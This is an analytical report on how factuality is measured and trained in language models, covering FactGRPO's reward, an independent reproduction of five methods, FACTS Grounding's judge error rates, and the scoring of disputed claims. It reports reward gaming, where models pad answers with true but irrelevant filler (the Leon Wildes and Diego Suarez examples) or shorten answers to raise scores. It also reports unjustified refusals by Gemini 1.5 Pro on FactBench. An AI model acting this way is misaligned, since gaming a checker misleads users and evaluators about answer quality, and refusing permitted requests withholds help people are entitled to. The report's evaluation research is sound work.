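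Chen and colleagues designed a reward that addresses length and relevance directly. An answer in the wrong format gets −1, and any other answer gets the sum of three terms:

> reward = S/(1 + T) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × R

The first term is almost the same as precision. Adding 1 to T avoids division by zero when an answer has no claims. The second term rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each further supported claim worth less than the one before. In the third term, R is 1 if a judge model rates the answer above one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights on detail and relevance.

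The relevance term was added because of a problem in early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes is, the model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and instead offered a long list of correct facts about immigration law. These facts are filler claims, which have support but don't help answer the question.

The first term, S/(1 + T), rewards filler even without a bonus for detail, because a supported claim always raises it, however little the claim has to do with the question. An answer with ten claims, five of them supported, gets 5/11, or 0.45. If the writer adds ten true statements about immigration law, the term rises to 15/21, or 0.71. In Chen and colleagues' main setting, μ is 0.1, so the relevance term can lower the score by at most 0.1, which is less than the 0.26 gained through filler.

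They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different combinations of the terms and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward terms | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
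| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model with the best precision had the worst win rate. It also had more supported claims than the untrained model, so its F1@K would have been higher too. Chen and colleagues looked at its answers and found that general statements with little relevance to the question had inflated both its precision and its number of supported claims.

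Adding the relevance term lowered precision by less than two points compared with training on precision alone, and raised the win rate above 50%. Chen and colleagues chose this version as their main model. Its precision was 23.1 points higher than the untrained model's, and it made 23% more supported claims and about half as many unsupported ones. Even a small weight can therefore discourage filler, at least if training continues long enough. When they raised the weight on detail to 0.1, the win rate fell below 50% again.

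*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds similar safeguards by combining its factuality reward with a penalty for excessive length and a general quality score from a model trained on human preferences.

### Five methods rebuilt on one model

The published gains of these methods are not comparable because their developers used different starting models, prompts, judges and scoring rules. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent attempt to reproduce five of the methods. They first rebuilt each one in its original setting, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five and scored the resulting models the same way.

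FLAME teaches a model to prefer the high-precision answers among those it gives to fact-seeking prompts. Amatya and colleagues use the name FactGRPO for Chen and colleagues' method. The other three are FactAlign, KnowRL and FAITH. FAITH rewards correct short answers and adjusts the reward to what the model seems to know.

The common test used 495 biography prompts and 253 general fact-seeking ones, with VeriScore as the checker. Amatya and colleagues calculated precision twice, once for all claims and once with their relevance filter. Answers without claims counted as zero. The final column gives F1@20 with the filter.

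| Model | Biographies: precision, then with filter | General prompts: precision, then with filter | Biographies: F1@20 with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% → 28.3% | 61.8% → 49.1% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 33.8% → 29.4% | 62.1% → 50.0% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 34.3% → 28.4% | 59.8% → 48.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 28.1% → 23.7% | 58.2% → 47.1% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% → 30.1% | 62.4% → 47.1% | 0.342 |
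| FAITH | 37.4% → 37.2% | 10.1% → 9.7% | 0.036 |

No method gave a substantial improvement over the untrained model. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, but its one-sentence replies contained an average of 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12 for the untrained model. The only other statistically significant gain was FactGRPO's 0.017 in F1@20 on biographies with the filter. That gain depended on K, which was set to the pool's median of 20. Adding FactGRPO's own answers to the pool would have raised the median to 23, and the gain disappears at that value.

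The relevance filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general prompts for every model that wrote long answers. The human audit described earlier confirmed only 55% of the filter's removals, so these drops are upper limits. They are still large compared with the differences between methods. On general prompts, the filter moved FactGRPO from the highest precision to two points below the untrained model.

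Some of FactGRPO's answers closely resemble the Leon Wildes case. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model replied that it wasn't sure it had any information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named several famous designers. The first term of the reward was 0.93. If the reply had stopped after the first statement, it would have made no claims and that term would have been zero. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model described the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa instead and received 0.67.

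These examples come from a first run that omitted the relevance term from the reward by mistake. Amatya and colleagues repeated the training with the full reward and got nearly the same scores. In both runs, biographies with more filler claims received higher rewards on average.

That shows that the reward gives credit for filler, but not that training with it made the model produce more. Filler claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, at the low end of the 36% to 46% range for methods that answered at length. An 8-billion-parameter model with little information about a person may turn to related facts however it was trained.

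The effect on short questions was clearer and worse. On SimpleQA, the untrained model declined 81% of questions and answered 15% wrongly, while FactGRPO declined only 41% and answered 53% wrongly. Because FactGRPO also got slightly more questions right, it had the highest score of the six models on a measure that averages overall accuracy with accuracy on attempted questions. Most of this change came before reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues first train the model on sample answers, and after that stage it already declined only 42% of questions.

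### Reconciling the results

Amatya and colleagues' results differ sharply from the published ones, even in the settings that the original developers used:

| Method and measure | Published | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: FActScore gain over standard training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME: win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign: F1@100 gain for Gemma-2B | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| FactGRPO: precision gain on biographies | +21.2 | +1.1 |
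| FactGRPO: precision gain on general prompts | +19.5 | +2.8 |
| FAITH: average precision gain on short questions | +1.2 | +0.3 |

Several of these comparisons are weaker than they look. Amatya and colleagues left out FactAlign's general training data. Huang and Chen had reported that the gain disappears without this data, so the failed attempt agrees with their finding. The model Huang and Chen released did produce the 2.7-point gain described earlier. Readers would want this sort of gain, because the model made about as many claims per answer as its starting model, but unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0 and supported ones rose from 30.5 to 32.4.

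The rebuilt FactGRPO trained for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original number, and updated only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Amatya and colleagues say their result puts a limit on what a tenth of the training can achieve and does not test the full method. The rebuilt FAITH received about a fifth of a full pass through its training questions and lacked the original's final stage, which corrects answers with retrieved evidence.

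The common test has similar limits. Amatya and colleagues used one small model and trained each method only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs. For the methods with both stages, the reinforcement or preference training changed long-form precision and F1@K by less than three points after the first stage. That is too small a change to infer much about how each reward would affect a model after full training. KnowRL and FAITH also used rewards designed for short questions with known answers. FAITH's developers present it as a general method, but its training examples were short answers, and its biographies shrank from 274 words to three after the first stage.

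Chen and colleagues changed one term at a time, so their experiments provide better evidence about what a reward does over a full training run. Their final model made far fewer unsupported claims by VeriScore's count, and they tested it with a different version of the checker than the one used in training. However, both versions follow the same procedure, so the model could have learned to write claims that this procedure tends to accept. They acknowledge this risk but did not have people check the answers.

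The win rate isn't a reliable measure of accuracy either. The same judge preferred the answers of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, to those of the similar-sized Qwen 2.5 in 68% of comparisons, even though QwQ's precision was 13 points lower. A win rate above 50% suggests that the trained model's answers are still useful and on topic, but it is weak evidence that they contain fewer errors.

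## FACTS Grounding: judging a whole answer against a document

FACTS Grounding, which Google researchers launched in December 2024, passes an answer only if the supplied document supports all of it. A model's score is the percentage of its answers that pass, averaged over several judge models. The judges often misapply the rule for passing, and scores fell sharply when Google replaced them a year later.

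### The prompts

Contractors wrote the 1,719 prompts. Each one contains a document, a request, and an instruction to rely only on that document. In one, the user asks how window-cleaning robots work and what they mean for people who clean skyscrapers for a living. In another, the document is about federal marijuana prosecutions, and the user asks what the First Circuit, a US appeals court, concluded.

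The documents cover medicine (29%), law (22%), internet and technology (19%), finance (18%) and retail (11%). The longest has 32,000 tokens, which Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) puts at roughly 20,000 words. The average is 2,500 tokens, or about 1,600 words at the same ratio. Scores therefore mostly reflect how well models answer from documents the length of a magazine article, not a long contract or an annual report.

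About three fifths of the requests ask the model to find facts, or to find and summarise them. Jacovi and colleagues excluded requests that required creativity, expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning. These exclusions keep other skills from affecting the score, but leave out much of what a lawyer or doctor would ask about a document.

The documents came from the web, so they may be in models' training data. Jacovi and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the requests are new and all the leading models were trained on web text. Google published 860 of the prompts and kept 859 private, so that developers can't train their models on the whole test. The leaderboard score is the average of a model's scores on the two sets.

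### One unsupported claim is enough to fail

The 2024 version used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. Each judge reads the request, the document and the answer, then labels the whole answer accurate or inaccurate. Greetings, opinions and disclaimers need no support from the document. The benchmark averages the three judges' pass rates, so an answer that only two judges label accurate counts as two thirds of a pass.

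Suppose a model summarises a study of pregnancy after 40. It reports twelve findings correctly, then adds that fertility declines with age, which is true but not in the study. The answer fails, and it gets the same score as if the model had invented all twelve findings.

This rule favours short answers, whereas F1@K often favours long ones. If each claim has a 99% chance of being grounded, independently of the others, an answer with 20 claims passes 82% of the time and one with 40 claims only 67%. A model could therefore raise its score by writing less. To discourage this, the judges also check whether each answer addresses the request, and an answer that fails this check counts as inaccurate.

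### How often the 2024 judges were right

Jacovi and colleagues tested the judges on 402 answers that people had already labelled, using seven sets of instructions for each judge. With the simplest set, the judge just gave a verdict on the whole answer, and GPT-4o passed 94% of the ungrounded answers.

It passed only 32% under instructions to label every sentence, quote the supporting passage, and treat a sentence as unsupported unless the evidence was indisputable. In one example from these instructions, the document gives the colours of apples and bananas, so the sentence "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported. FACTS Grounding gives one verdict per answer, but all three judges did best when they checked the answer sentence by sentence.

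The researchers chose each judge's instructions using macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies grounded answers and how well it identifies ungrounded ones. Plain accuracy would have been misleading because, by their count, 87% of the test answers were grounded, and a judge that passed every answer would have been 87% accurate.

A lenient judge can still get a higher macro-F1 than a stricter one. The instructions chosen for Claude scored 70.2 and passed 45% of ungrounded answers. Another set scored 68.9 and passed only 21%, but it failed twice as many grounded answers and required a separate check of each passage.

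The next table shows the error rates of the chosen judges. The last two columns apply the formula from the FActScore section to whole answers, first for a model whose answers are 87% grounded and then for a perfect one.

| Judge | Ungrounded answers passed | Grounded answers failed | Score at 87% grounded | Score at 100% grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% | 76% | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% | 83% | 89% |
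| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% | 90% | 95% |
| Average | 45% | 11% | 83% | 89% |

The same answers would score from 76% to 90%, depending on the judge. The three-judge average is only four points below the true figure because many of the judges' mistakes cancel out, as with FActScore.

At these error rates, a model that never made an ungrounded claim would score about 89%, and one whose answers were all ungrounded would score about 45%. The actual results are consistent with the upper limit. Among the nine models in the first comparison, the highest score on either half of the prompts was 82.0% with GPT-4o as the judge, 88.0% with Claude and 91.5% with Gemini.

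These limits are rough because the test set had only about 62 ungrounded answers, so each false-pass rate could easily be off by ten points. The researchers also used the same answers to choose the instructions and to measure the error rates, which probably makes the rates look slightly better than they are.

### The eligibility filter

To check whether an answer addresses the request, each judge compares it with a baseline answer and looks for major problems. For example, a user might ask why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model might reply that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. This reply is grounded but useless, because it doesn't say what the challenges were. The check disqualifies an answer only if all three judges find a major problem.

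Jacovi and colleagues tested this step on 450 labelled answers. Their table gives error rates for a "positive" class, which almost certainly means ineligible answers, since the filter removes so few answers in practice. On that reading, Claude missed 63% of ineligible answers, Gemini 74% and GPT-4o 81%. The filter removes an answer only when all three judges find it ineligible, so it can catch at most the 19% that GPT-4o catches. For the same reason, it should wrongly remove at most about 5% of eligible answers.

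The judges receive the request but not the document, because they did worse when they had both. They can recognise a vague reply, but they cannot tell when an answer gives only one of four reasons in the document. The filter lowered average scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. It discourages empty answers, but a model can still raise its score by leaving out details it might get wrong.

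### New judges for the same prompts

Version 2, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in December 2025, keeps the prompts but replaces the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. It also uses slightly different instructions. The researchers tested the old and new judges on 320 more answers with human labels.

They report precision and recall instead of false-pass rates, but the false-pass rates can be calculated from these. The percentages fit a test set of 252 grounded and 68 ungrounded answers. GPT-5's recall was 72.62%, so it passed 183 of the grounded answers. Its precision was 89.27%, so it passed 205 answers in total, including 22 of the 68 ungrounded ones. The same steps give the rest of this table. The old judges used the version 1 instructions.

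| Judge | Ungrounded answers passed | Grounded answers failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (new) | 35 of 68 (51%) | 42 of 252 (17%) |
| GPT-5 (new) | 22 of 68 (32%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |
| GPT-4o (old) | 48 of 68 (71%) | 29 of 252 (12%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 49 of 68 (72%) | 54 of 252 (21%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (old) | 58 of 68 (85%) | 3 of 252 (1%) |

The new judges are better at catching ungrounded answers, but one still passes about half of them and another about a third. Those rates are close to the old judges' rates on the 2024 test set. The old judges did much worse on the new test set, perhaps because newer models make subtler mistakes. A judge's error rates can therefore go out of date even if the judge doesn't change.

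The new judges also reject good answers more often. On this test set, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 76% of the time and GPT-5 72%, while a judge that passed every answer would have been right 79% of the time. At the two judges' error rates, a perfect model would score about 78%, and a model with no grounded answers would score about 42%. A one-point difference on the leaderboard would then represent a difference of almost three percentage points in the share of grounded answers.

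However, these rates can't apply equally to every model, because OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% on version 2, below the supposed minimum. The judges probably catch more of the bad answers from a model that makes many ungrounded claims, since an answer with five such claims gives a judge five chances to notice one. The filter may also have disqualified some of o3's answers.

### One model, two scores

Google DeepMind listed a score of 87.8% for a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, alongside rival models' scores from the Kaggle leaderboard. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% on version 2. The next table lists four models scored under both versions. The version 1 score for Gemini 2.5 Flash comes from LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*.

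| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.8% | 74.2% | −13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.3% | 69.9% | −15.4 |
| o3 | 69.6% | 36.2% | −33.4 |
| o4-mini | 62.1% | 29.3% | −32.8 |

The prompts were the same, so most of the drop probably comes from the judges and their instructions, though model releases and settings may also have differed. A later version 2 score below 87.8% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the quality of the answers declined.

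The change wasn't uniform either. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over o3 grew from 18 points to 38. The new judges may have caught errors in o3's answers that the old ones missed, or they may penalise its writing style more. Favouritism towards a judge's own company is an unlikely explanation, because one of the two new judges is an OpenAI model. Without human labels for o3's answers, it isn't clear which gap is more accurate.

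### The FACTS suite

Version 2 of FACTS Grounding is one of four parts of the FACTS Benchmark Suite. The Parametric part has 2,104 short questions that models must answer from memory, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. The researchers kept only questions that five open models had all answered wrongly. The Search part has 1,884 questions that usually take several searches, such as what three boxers' birth years add up to. Every model uses the same search engine. The Multimodal part has 1,522 questions about images. Answers to these must include most of the facts that people marked as essential, and must not contradict the image, common knowledge or the list of facts.

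The overall FACTS Score is the average of the four parts. Here are some of the December 2025 results, in percent:

| Model | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search | FACTS Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 61.8 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 52.0 |
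| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 41.0 | 30.7 | 60.0 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 41.8 | 43.2 | 62.4 | 49.4 |

No model had scored above 70% overall, which VentureBeat's *The 70% factuality ceiling* called a "factuality wall". The judges may partly explain this, since a perfect model might score only about 78% on Grounding. The FACTS Score is also a poor guide to factuality in long answers, because half of it comes from short questions with a single correct answer.

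By late March 2026, GPT-5.2 led Grounding on Kaggle with 76.2%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). That is just below the estimated maximum of 78%, so the judges may soon be unable to tell the best models apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Search with 85.6%, Parametric with 78.9% and the overall ranking with 67.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro still led Multimodal with 46.9%.

The top overall score was lower than the 68.8% that Gemini 3 Pro scored in December, so Kaggle had presumably removed or rescored that model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since March, so these standings are probably out of date.

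### Newer models with lower scores

Newer models don't always do better on Grounding. Gemini 3 Pro scored five points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points lower than GPT-5. Both differences are well outside the published margins of error of about two points, although those margins account only for the choice of prompts, not the judges' mistakes.

GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on all four parts of the suite, which suggests a general cause for its decline, perhaps the testers' settings. Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, got worse on Grounding but improved greatly on Parametric and Search. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) highlighted that the model's error rate had fallen by 55% on Search and 35% on Parametric. On Grounding, its share of failed answers rose by a fifth, from 25.8% to 31.0%.

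Knowing more facts isn't enough to keep an answer within a document. Gemini 2.5 Flash did far worse than o3 on Parametric but scored almost twice as high on Grounding. Extra knowledge might hurt, because it gives a model more outside facts to add. The leaderboard doesn't show whether this happens, because its pass rates don't separate failures caused by added facts from those caused by contradictions or by missing the request.

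The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports a similar pattern in Google's search summaries. The start-up Oumi found that their accuracy rose from 85% to 91% after an upgrade from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. Google said the study had "serious holes", and Oumi's automatic checker makes mistakes.

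### Vectara's summarisation leaderboard

The software company Vectara has run a narrower grounding test since 2023. Models summarise articles from a private collection, and a specialised detector called HHEM gives each summary a score from 0 to 1. Vectara counts any summary scoring below 0.5 as a hallucination. Like FACTS Grounding, the test gives each answer a single pass or fail, but it covers only summaries and uses one small detector instead of a panel of general-purpose models.

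A detector makes it cheaper to check many summaries, but Jacovi and colleagues warn that specialised detectors often can't handle long documents or the reasoning that some claims require. Vectara's own researchers acknowledge limits in current detection methods. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), they present FaithJudge, a judge model that uses human-marked examples of hallucinations.

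Vectara also had to make its test harder. According to Plushcap's *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*, it expanded the collection from 1,000 articles to over 7,700 because too many models had bunched together at the top. The articles range from 50 to 24,000 words, according to DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*. Vectara also reports how often each model answers and how long its summaries are, which helps readers notice a model that scores well by writing very little.

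AI CERTs' *Generative AI Hallucination Tracker Reaches New Milestone* reports that Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6% on the new collection, compared with 3.3% for the smaller and older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These results come from different articles and a different checker, so Gemini 3 Pro's lower FACTS Grounding score is less likely to be just an artifact of Google's judges.

### When a developer scores its rivals

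Google's models took the top three places on the first FACTS Grounding leaderboard, and *Google's DeepMind Aims to Fix LLMs' Lying Ways* remarked that critics might wonder why. Google chose the prompts, the judges and the scoring rule, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

Using judges from several companies reduces the effect of a judge's bias toward its own model. Jacovi and colleagues found that judges scored their own model's answers 3.23 points higher on average than those of other models. If the other two judges are neutral, a bias of that size adds only about one point to the three-judge average.

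The published results allow a stricter test, which is to remove Google's judge and average the scores from GPT-4o and Claude alone:

| Model | All three judges | Without Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 83.6% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82.9% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.0% | 76.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.4% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.8% | 75.2% |

Two Gemini models still lead when only models from Google's competitors judge the answers, so bias in Google's judge doesn't explain their lead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, narrowly replaces Gemini 1.5 Pro in third place.

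Version 2 offers less protection because it has no judge from Anthropic or xAI. If the bias is still about three points, models from Google and OpenAI gain about 1.6 points that other companies' models don't. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 also judge their own answers, and in December 2025 they came second and third on Grounding. A bias of this size could change whether they rank above Gemini 3 Pro, which was less than a point behind, but it is too small to explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's 12-point lead over Claude Opus 4.5.

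The other parts of the suite rely even more on Google's models. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only judge for Parametric, though Cheng and colleagues found that a panel with models from OpenAI and xAI gave the same ranking. They also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to select the questions, keeping only those for which it had found an answer on Wikipedia. The selection for Search put Google's models at a disadvantage, because the researchers removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching.

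Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, holds the private prompts and runs the tests. This separates the testing from the teams that build Gemini, but Kaggle isn't an independent tester because Google owns it.

Outsiders can repeat the public half of the test, but a model's scores on the public and private halves sometimes differ by several points. In the 2024 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the public prompts and 76.9% on the private ones, and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 77.5% and 70.9%. For each of the seven models from Google and OpenAI, the two scores differed by at most about two points. On the public prompts alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have ranked above Gemini 1.5 Pro.

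Jacovi and colleagues divided the prompts by balanced random sampling and tested the models before releasing the public half, so training on the public prompts can't explain the gap. The gap may be due to chance. For Sonnet, most of it came from the eligibility filter, which lowered its score by about five points on the private prompts and one on the public ones. Outsiders can't examine the private prompts to find out why.

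Google DeepMind has also published comparisons before anyone else could check them, listing the FACTS suite among "held out internal" benchmarks in its launch table for Gemini 3 Pro. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, posted the same figures on 18 November, three weeks before the suite became public, and advised readers to look at which models and benchmarks a company leaves out. In the table, Gemini 3 Pro scored 70.5% and GPT-5.1 scored 50.8%. In December they scored 68.8% and 49.4%, and the other two models in the table also dropped by just over a point, so the early figures hadn't exaggerated Google's lead by much.

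Google's models also do well on some tests that other organisations run. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon came first on Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test, which penalises hallucinations. But that test measures recall, so it doesn't show how well a model sticks to a document. Vectara's leaderboard is closer to FACTS Grounding, and Gemini 3 Pro did poorly there.

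## Contested, unverifiable and misleading content

Calculating a judge model's error rate requires a correct verdict for every claim. Some claims don't have one, for example because sources disagree about how many people died in an attack or because nobody counted. Benchmark designers handle such claims differently, which affects whether a model scores best by avoiding a dispute, describing it or taking a side. When claims are checked separately, an answer can also pass every check and still mislead its reader.

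### How benchmarks handle unsettled claims

The easiest way to handle contested, unverifiable or misleading content is to choose prompts that avoid it. Min and colleagues tested FActScore on biographies partly for this reason, and they warn that the method doesn't suit evidence sources whose texts often conflict, or writing that deceives by implication.

FACTS Parametric removes most disputed questions before any model is tested. Cheng and colleagues had three people check each reference answer on the web and mark it "inaccurate" if reliable sources contradicted it, if the checkers found no support for it, or if sources disagreed. This label applies to reference answers, not to model responses. An annotator then corrected the question if a simple change would fix it, and otherwise the question was dropped. Similarly, the Search part of the suite keeps a question only if all three raters consider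 the answer correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years.

VeriScore drops unverifiable statements, such as opinions, when it extracts claims. It can still keep disputed claims, such as a death toll that sources disagree about, because they are specific enough to check.

In FACTS Grounding, the instructions that Jacovi and colleagues chose for two of the judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, include a "no_rad" label for opinions, disclaimers and other sentences that need no support. The instructions for the third judge, Claude, include only "accurate" and "inaccurate", and anything Claude can't verify is supposed to count as inaccurate. The same opinion could therefore pass with the first two judges and fail with Claude.

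FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore calculate precision from two labels, so a claim that the evidence leaves open normally counts as unsupported. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead labels such claims "undecidable". *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a collection of claims that journalists had checked, adds the label "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" to the usual supported, refuted and not enough evidence.

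### One disputed death toll

Suppose a model makes ten claims about the shelling of Port Maren, an invented town. The evidence supports nine. The tenth is "The shelling killed 400 people." The defence ministry gives that figure, but a human rights group counted 150 dead, and nobody has shown either to be wrong.

| Rule | What happens to the death toll | Result for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid disputed subjects | The prompt is not in the test | No score |
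| Drop the claim before checking | Nine claims remain | 9/9 (100%) |
| Exempt the sentence | A whole-answer judge ignores it | Pass |
| Count it as unsupported | One claim in ten fails | 9/10 (90%) |
| Fail an answer for one unsupported claim | The claim fails | Fail |
| Label it "undecidable" (FactBench) | It fails in precision and counts as half an error in a second score | 90%, and 0.16 |
| Label it "conflicting" (AVeriTeC) | The claim gets its own verdict | No score for the whole answer |

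The same text can score 90% or 100%, and pass or fail, depending on how strictly the rules treat a contested claim. In practice, the strict rules are more likely to apply. VeriScore would extract the claim, find that the search results conflict, and count it as unsupported. The judges in FACTS Grounding are unlikely to treat a number as an opinion.

FactBench's second score is a hallucination score:

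> hallucination score = (unsupported + 0.5 × undecidable) / √(verifiable claims)

The death toll claim adds 0.5/√10, or 0.16, to the score. A refuted claim would add twice as much. Because of the square root, the score is not an error rate. One refuted claim out of four gives 0.5, while 25 out of 100 gives 2.5, even though the share of errors is the same. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues chose this formula so that many correct claims in a long answer wouldn't mask its errors.

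### What each rule rewards

The next table shows the scores for several ways a model could write about the death toll if unsettled claims count as unsupported and K is 11.

| How the answer treats the death toll | Supported claims | Precision | F1@11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 9 of 9 | 100% | 0.90 |
| "The shelling killed 400 people" | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.86 |
| "Sources disagree about the death toll" | 10 of 10 | 100% | 0.95 |
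| "The ministry reported 400 deaths, and a rights group counted 150" | 11 of 11 | 100% | 1.00 |
| The same sentence, if the extractor drops the names of the sources | 9 of 11 | 82% | 0.82 |

When sources disagree about a death toll, attributing each figure to its source is best for the reader. It also gets the best score, but only if the extractor keeps the attribution. If the extractor reduces the sentence to "400 people died" and "150 people died", the most careful answer gets the worst score. A model trained on that score would learn to omit the death toll.

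Taking a side can also raise an answer's score. If every search result repeats the ministry's figure, a judge will accept it. Under F1@K, adding the figure to the nine supported claims raises the expected score if the chance of acceptance is above 45%. This rewards answers that give the figure most web pages repeat, which may just be the one that the better-known source published.

Precision leaves out refusals, so it also doesn't penalize a model for avoiding a subject. On the hardest FactBench prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined almost 10% of the time, far more often than the other models. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues considered a quarter of its refusals unjustified. In one case, the model treated a request for studies on the recommended interval between COVID vaccines as a request for medical advice. About half of the unjustified refusals came from an exaggerated concern about spreading misinformation.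 FactBench is newer than the model, so it can't have caused these refusals.

Hedging improves a model's score on some measures but not others. On FACTS Parametric, o3 declined to commit to an answer on 1.9% of questions and GPT-5 on 13.3%. Overall accuracy was slightly higher for o3, but GPT-5 was right more often when it did answer (64.3%, compared with 58.2% for o3). Because the test excludes most disputed questions, these figures show how models deal with gaps in their knowledge, not whether they hedge when experts disagree.

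### What "unsupported" hides

The label "unsupported" covers claims that call for different responses. A reader should reject a false claim, keep an open mind about an unproven one, and look further if the search missed the evidence. In the VeriScore sample described earlier, the evidence contradicted very few of the unsupported claims.

Parts of the same Wikipedia article can contradict each other. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims, including one that the film *Kick* had won its director, Sajid Nadiadwala, various awards for a debut. The text of a Wikipedia article supported this claim, but a table in the article listed only one award, and they concluded that the table was right. A checker who saw only the text would have accepted the claim.

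FactBench shows how much the merged label can matter. Its 1,000 prompts come from real chatbot conversations and cover 150 topics. A pipeline called VERIFY splits each answer into units and sets aside those that make no factual claim, such as questions and disclaimers. It then searches the web in up to five rounds and labels each remaining unit supported, unsupported or undecidable. It uses "unsupported" only if it finds clear evidence against the unit.

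On the hard prompts, Llama 3.1 405B had a factual precision of 68.6%, slightly below the 70.1% of the smaller Llama 3.1 70B. Across the whole benchmark, however, a smaller share of the larger model's claims were unsupported. Its precision was lower because it had the highest share of undecidable claims of the four models compared, which Fatahi Bayat and colleagues attribute to subjective adjectives such as "solid" and "well-known". A reader who saw only the precision scores might mistake these undecidable claims for false ones.

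The human evaluation of VERIFY can't confirm that it correctly separates refuted claims from undecidable ones, because annotators labelled each of the 4,467 units either "factual" or "other", and "other" covered both. Among the methods tested, VERIFY's results correlated most strongly with the annotators' labels. However, 84.6% of the claims accepted by Factcheck-GPT, a rival method, were factual, compared with 75.1% for VERIFY. When Factcheck-GPT finds no evidence, it relies on the judge model's memory, whereas VERIFY labels the claim undecidable. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues attribute the gap to VERIFY's caution, but this explanation seems incomplete because a cautious method should accept fewer false claims.

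### A separate verdict for conflicting evidence

AVeriTeC contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. For each claim, an annotator wrote questions, answered them from web pages and chose a verdict. A second annotator then chose a verdict after seeing only the questions and answers. If the two disagreed, new annotators repeated the process, and the claim was dropped if they also disagreed. This makes the labels more reliable but probably removes some of the most contested claims.

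The fourth verdict covers both claims on which sources legitimately disagree and claims that are technically true but misleading because they leave out important context. Between 6% and 8% of the claims in each part of the dataset have this label.

Early systems almost never got it right. The table shows F1 scores, from 0 to 1, for three of the verdicts.

| System | Supported | Refuted | Conflicting |
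|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with the annotators' evidence | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Baseline with its own searches | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| ChatGPT without search | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

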